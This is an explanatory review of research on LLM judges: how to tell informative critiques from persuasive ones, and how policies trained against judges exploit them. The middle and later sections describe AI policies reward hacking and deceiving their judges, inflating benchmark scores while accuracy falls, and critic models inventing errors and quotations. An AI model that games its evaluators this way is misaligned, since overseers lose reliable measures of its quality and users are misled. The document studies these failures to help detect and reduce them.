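An informative critique should make readers more likely to accept a correct verdict and less likely to accept a wrong one, because an attempt to justify a wrong verdict gives them flaws they can notice. A critique that is merely persuasive makes them more likely to accept either kind of verdict. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by measuring the effect of critiques on correct and wrong verdicts separately.

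The table gives invented figures for readers who see only a judge's verdicts and for readers who see the same verdicts with critiques in one of two styles. The last column shows how often readers decide correctly, by accepting a right verdict or rejecting a wrong one, if 80% of the judge's verdicts are right.

| What readers see | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
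|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 | 66% |
| Verdict with critique in style A | 85% | 35% | 1.42 | −0.33 | 81% |
| Verdict with critique in style B | 85% | 68% | 0.57 | −0.75 | 74% |

Style A informs readers, whereas style B persuades them, since d′ hardly changes and they accept more verdicts, both right and wrong. Style B still raises the share of correct decisions from 66% to 74%, because most of the verdicts are right and readers do better by agreeing more often. Accepting every verdict without reading the explanations would raise that share to 80%. Style B is an improvement if the purpose is to get more correct decisions from a judge that is usually right, but it makes people worse at catching the judge's mistakes, which shows only in the column for wrong verdicts.

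The comparison group has to see the verdict without the critique. Otherwise the test will mix the critique's influence with the verdict's, which was large in the experiment with suggested labels. The wrong verdicts should be the judge's own mistakes. A model told to defend a verdict it would normally reject may argue clumsily, and readers will then seem better at spotting wrong verdicts than they are.

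The two kinds of wrong verdict also need to be counted separately. A critique can defend a bad response, as the author's explanations did in most of the experiments with models, or attack a good one, as CriticGPT did when it invented bugs. Readers may be wary of praise but still believe any criticism that sounds specific, and a single average would hide that difference.

The same experiment could include another group that sees critiques of both sides. These critiques would pass if readers accepted fewer wrong verdicts without rejecting an equal number of right ones. In a cheaper variant, the judge writes the best critique it can for each of the two verdicts, and each reader sees one at random. If readers side with whichever critique they see, and do so as often when its verdict is wrong as when it is right, the critiques are only persuading them. Because the judge writes these critiques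 to order, this variant measures how easily readers are swayed and can't replace a test on natural mistakes.

The main practical obstacle is that good judges make few mistakes. If a judge is right 95% of the time, 1,000 random verdicts include only about 50 wrong ones. With one reader per verdict, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points for the acceptance rate of wrong verdicts and about 10 for the difference between two groups of readers. Researchers can instead choose items so that about half of the verdicts are wrong, as long as they report acceptance rates for right and wrong verdicts separately and don't tell readers the mix. Cai and colleagues recommend the same separate reporting for judge models, where the test needs only a set of labelled answers and two runs of the judge.

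## What happens when models are trained against critique-writing judges

Benchmarks such as RewardBench test a judge on a fixed set of responses. When a judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy changes in reaction to its scores. Training reinforces whatever the judge overrates, so a fault that hardly matters on a benchmark can ruin the training.

Suppose a judge scores 98% of ordinary responses correctly. It gives the other 2% a 9 out of 10 because they end with a confident summary, whatever comes before it. In training, GRPO reinforces the higher-scoring responses, so confident summaries become more common. Eventually nearly every response ends with one and gets a 9. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means the policy's reward rises without any improvement at the task.

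*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the benchmark's responses differ substantially from the policy's. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 strongly predicted how well reward models picked the best of several responses, which leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

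Lai and colleagues compared two critique-writing judges, Qwen3 14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on three benchmarks. They used each judge to supply the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3 14B kept improving on outside tests, while the other policy's average score collapsed. RRM-32B had given wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3 14B. Lai and colleagues conclude that the policy trained with RRM-32B learned to exploit the features that judge praised in its wrong reasons. That is plausible, but the judges also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't prove it.

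### A controlled comparison

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran the most detailed experiment on whether a judge's reasoning helps the policy. Their design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). One strong model, the reference judge, stands in for the preferences that training is supposed to satisfy. The researchers train smaller judges on its scores, then train policies against the smaller judges. At any point, they can score a policy's outputs with the reference judge to check whether the policy has really improved.

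The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model with private reasoning that researchers can read. It scored responses to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of the resulting examples to train two kinds of judge from Qwen3 models. Non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score immediately. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and score, and were then trained with GRPO. Users see only the score, so the private reasoning takes the place of a written critique.

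In the GRPO stage, a judge that predicts ŝ when the reference score is s earns:

reward = (81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

The 81 is the largest possible squared error, 9². Predicting 5 when the label is 7 gives a reward of (81 − 4) / 81, or about 0.95. Predicting 0 when the label is 9 gives 0, and an output without a valid score gives −1. This stage mostly taught the judges to finish their outputs properly, which cut the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%. The judges learned to score mainly through imitation.

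Judges with and without reasoning performed similarly on a static test of 738 examples. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With 100 as perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, while the reasoning judges scored 85.9 at 4 billion parameters and 89.3 at 8 billion. A developer with only these figures might well have chosen the 14B judge, because it doesn't have to write hundreds of words before each score.

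The researchers then trained three small policies, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's expected score. Hosting a reasoning judge took as many processors as training the policy.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up with the maximum score of 9 from those judges. The reference judge's scores for the same policies rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger training judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. In a test with the 14B judge and the Llama policy, penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent the fall either, at any of four penalty strengths.

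Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also got nearly the maximum from their own judge, but this time the reference judge agreed. Its scores climbed slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. (A 1.7B reasoning judge was too weak for this, and its policies declined, though less severely than those trained without reasoning.)

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had earned these high scores by deceiving the judges.

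The judges already had instructions to treat any output crafted to win a high score as very poor, and stronger warnings to the reference judge didn't help. The outputs also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and which Arena-Hard-V2 uses to compare each model's responses with those of a fixed opponent. The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on a second set of difficult requests. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs, scored 90.8% and 86.2%, close to o3 on both sets. These scores made a deceptive 8-billion-parameter model look like one of the strongest models of early 2025.

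### What the reasoning judges had learned

Liu and colleagues also varied how they built the judges. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge on the static test, and how the reference judge's scores changed when policies trained against that judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
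| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Fell sharply |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but not consistently high |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, imitated reasoning, full length | 85.9 | Kept rising |

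With rubrics that the reference judge wrote separately for each request, the 14B judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained against it still failed. A 4B judge that learned to reason through GRPO alone had an agreement of 85.1, less than a point below the 4B judge that imitated the reference judge's reasoning. Yet of these two 4B judges, only the one trained through GRPO alone produced policies that failed when the reference judge evaluated them.

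The judges whose policies kept scoring well had all learned long reasoning from the reference judge. Imitating it probably made them miss the same flaws it missed, as well as score ordinary responses similarly. A policy that learned to exploit their weaknesses would then also exploit the reference judge's, so both scores would rise together. A non-reasoning judge has more faults that the reference judge doesn't share, and a policy that exploits those gets low scores from the reference judge. If so, learning to reason this way kept the reference judge from detecting when a policy had fooled the other judges, but didn't make them hard to fool.

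Liu and colleagues call the reasoning judges more effective, but only "under the evaluation of the gold-standard judge". The explanation could be tested by showing the deceptive outputs to judges that never learned the reference judge's reasoning, which should give them lower scores. It is incomplete, because GPT-4.1 also scored such outputs highly, so some of the faults must be common to many models. The study also has no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether any of the policies became more useful to people before they went wrong.

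### A reference judge that doesn't reason

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) seem to contradict this result in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write stories, using Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on Reddit votes, that gives its verdict without reasoning. At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with the reference judge more often than answer-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with an answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of direct comparisons.

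The two studies are consistent if a judge's success depends on how closely it resembles the reference judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the reference judge reasoned at length, and the judges that had copied its reasoning did best. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the reference judge answered immediately, and so did the more successful judges. The reasoning judges in that study were also trained with GRPO alone, like the ones that failed in Liu and colleagues' ablation. Raychev and colleagues suggest that shared preferences may explain part of the advantage, but they didn't test this.

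The researchers' own checks suggest that the advantage may not matter much to readers. A different Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42, about what chance would give. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy's best-rated checkpoint opened with the same line.

They also trained policies using rewards from versions of one 4B reasoning judge saved at different points in its training. The version that was 79.2% accurate on the static test produced a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. This is a single comparison, though, and the reference judge again decided which policy was better.

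### Checking the judge against right answers

In mathematics, researchers can check a judge's verdicts against the right answers, so they don't have to rely on a reference judge that may itself be wrong. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to produce answers it would accept. The model had to answer without showing much reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate rose little more than accuracy did.

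How often the judge accepted wrong answers depended heavily on what it wrote first. It still accepted 71.9% of them when Zhou told it to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. Used as a training reward, the second method kept false acceptances at zero. It works only if the judge can solve the problem and the problem has one right answer, so it offers little help with stories or advice.

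In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested 12 pairings of small policies and frozen judges that answer only yes or no. No policy's accuracy on new problems rose by more than four percentage points on average, but the judges' acceptance rates rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded them. In the pairing with the largest drop in accuracy, the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 62% to essentially 100%.

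Policies here tended to fool a judge less thoroughly if it had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones in static tests before training (rank correlation −0.69). These judges differed widely in ability, whereas Lai and colleagues' two judges were nearly equal. A benchmark may therefore be good enough to rule out a bad judge but not to choose between two good ones.

### Giving the judge an opponent's critique

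The judges in these experiments had to find every fault themselves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gave the judge a critique from a model with a reason to look for faults. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which a model supplies the reward.)

The model being trained, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved difficult competition-style math problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right and stayed fixed throughout training. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, the model being trained also acted as a critic, reading the solution and writing a short critique for the judge. The judge voted eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both roles were trained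 at the same time. The correct answers were used only to measure the results.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts match the right answers perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated. In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily during training. The policy's reward kept rising, even on new problems, while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

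The baseline also shows that writing a long assessment doesn't protect a judge. Early in training, the judge wrote about 3,000 words on each solution. By the end it wrote about 500, and its checks had become superficial. The judge never changed, so the policy's solutions must have caused the decline.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate, and 77.3% for a policy rewarded directly for correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the directly rewarded policy. These figures come from only three baseline runs, four debate runs, and one run with the answer key. The comparison is also weakened by differences in training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and half of each batch for the critic. Slower learning could itself delay reward hacking, and Kenton and colleagues report no baseline at the lower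 rate.

Their other experiments give better evidence that the arguments helped:

- **A weaker judge.** They turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The baseline policy exploited this judge fastest. Debate held up better, and debate in which the solver could answer the critique held up best, nearly matching the accuracy of ordinary debate with the full-strength judge. With the full-strength judge, the extra reply had made no difference.
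- **A critic that doesn't learn.** In preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. The critic apparently has to keep up with the policy's new tricks.
- **Other ways to help the judge.** When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the policy exploited it faster than in the baseline. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and didn't stop the decline.
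- **Instructions to mislead.** Some solvers had instructions to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instructions, and the solvers reached about the same peak accuracy as the others.

Training also overrode good instructions. The usual prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution, and late in training it rarely confirmed one. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording.

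A critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic facing the weakened judge learned to invent errors and quotations, and the judge often accepted them.

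Kenton and colleagues trained the critic separately on solutions from a fixed model to see whether it could do better. It learned to classify the solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to give the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.
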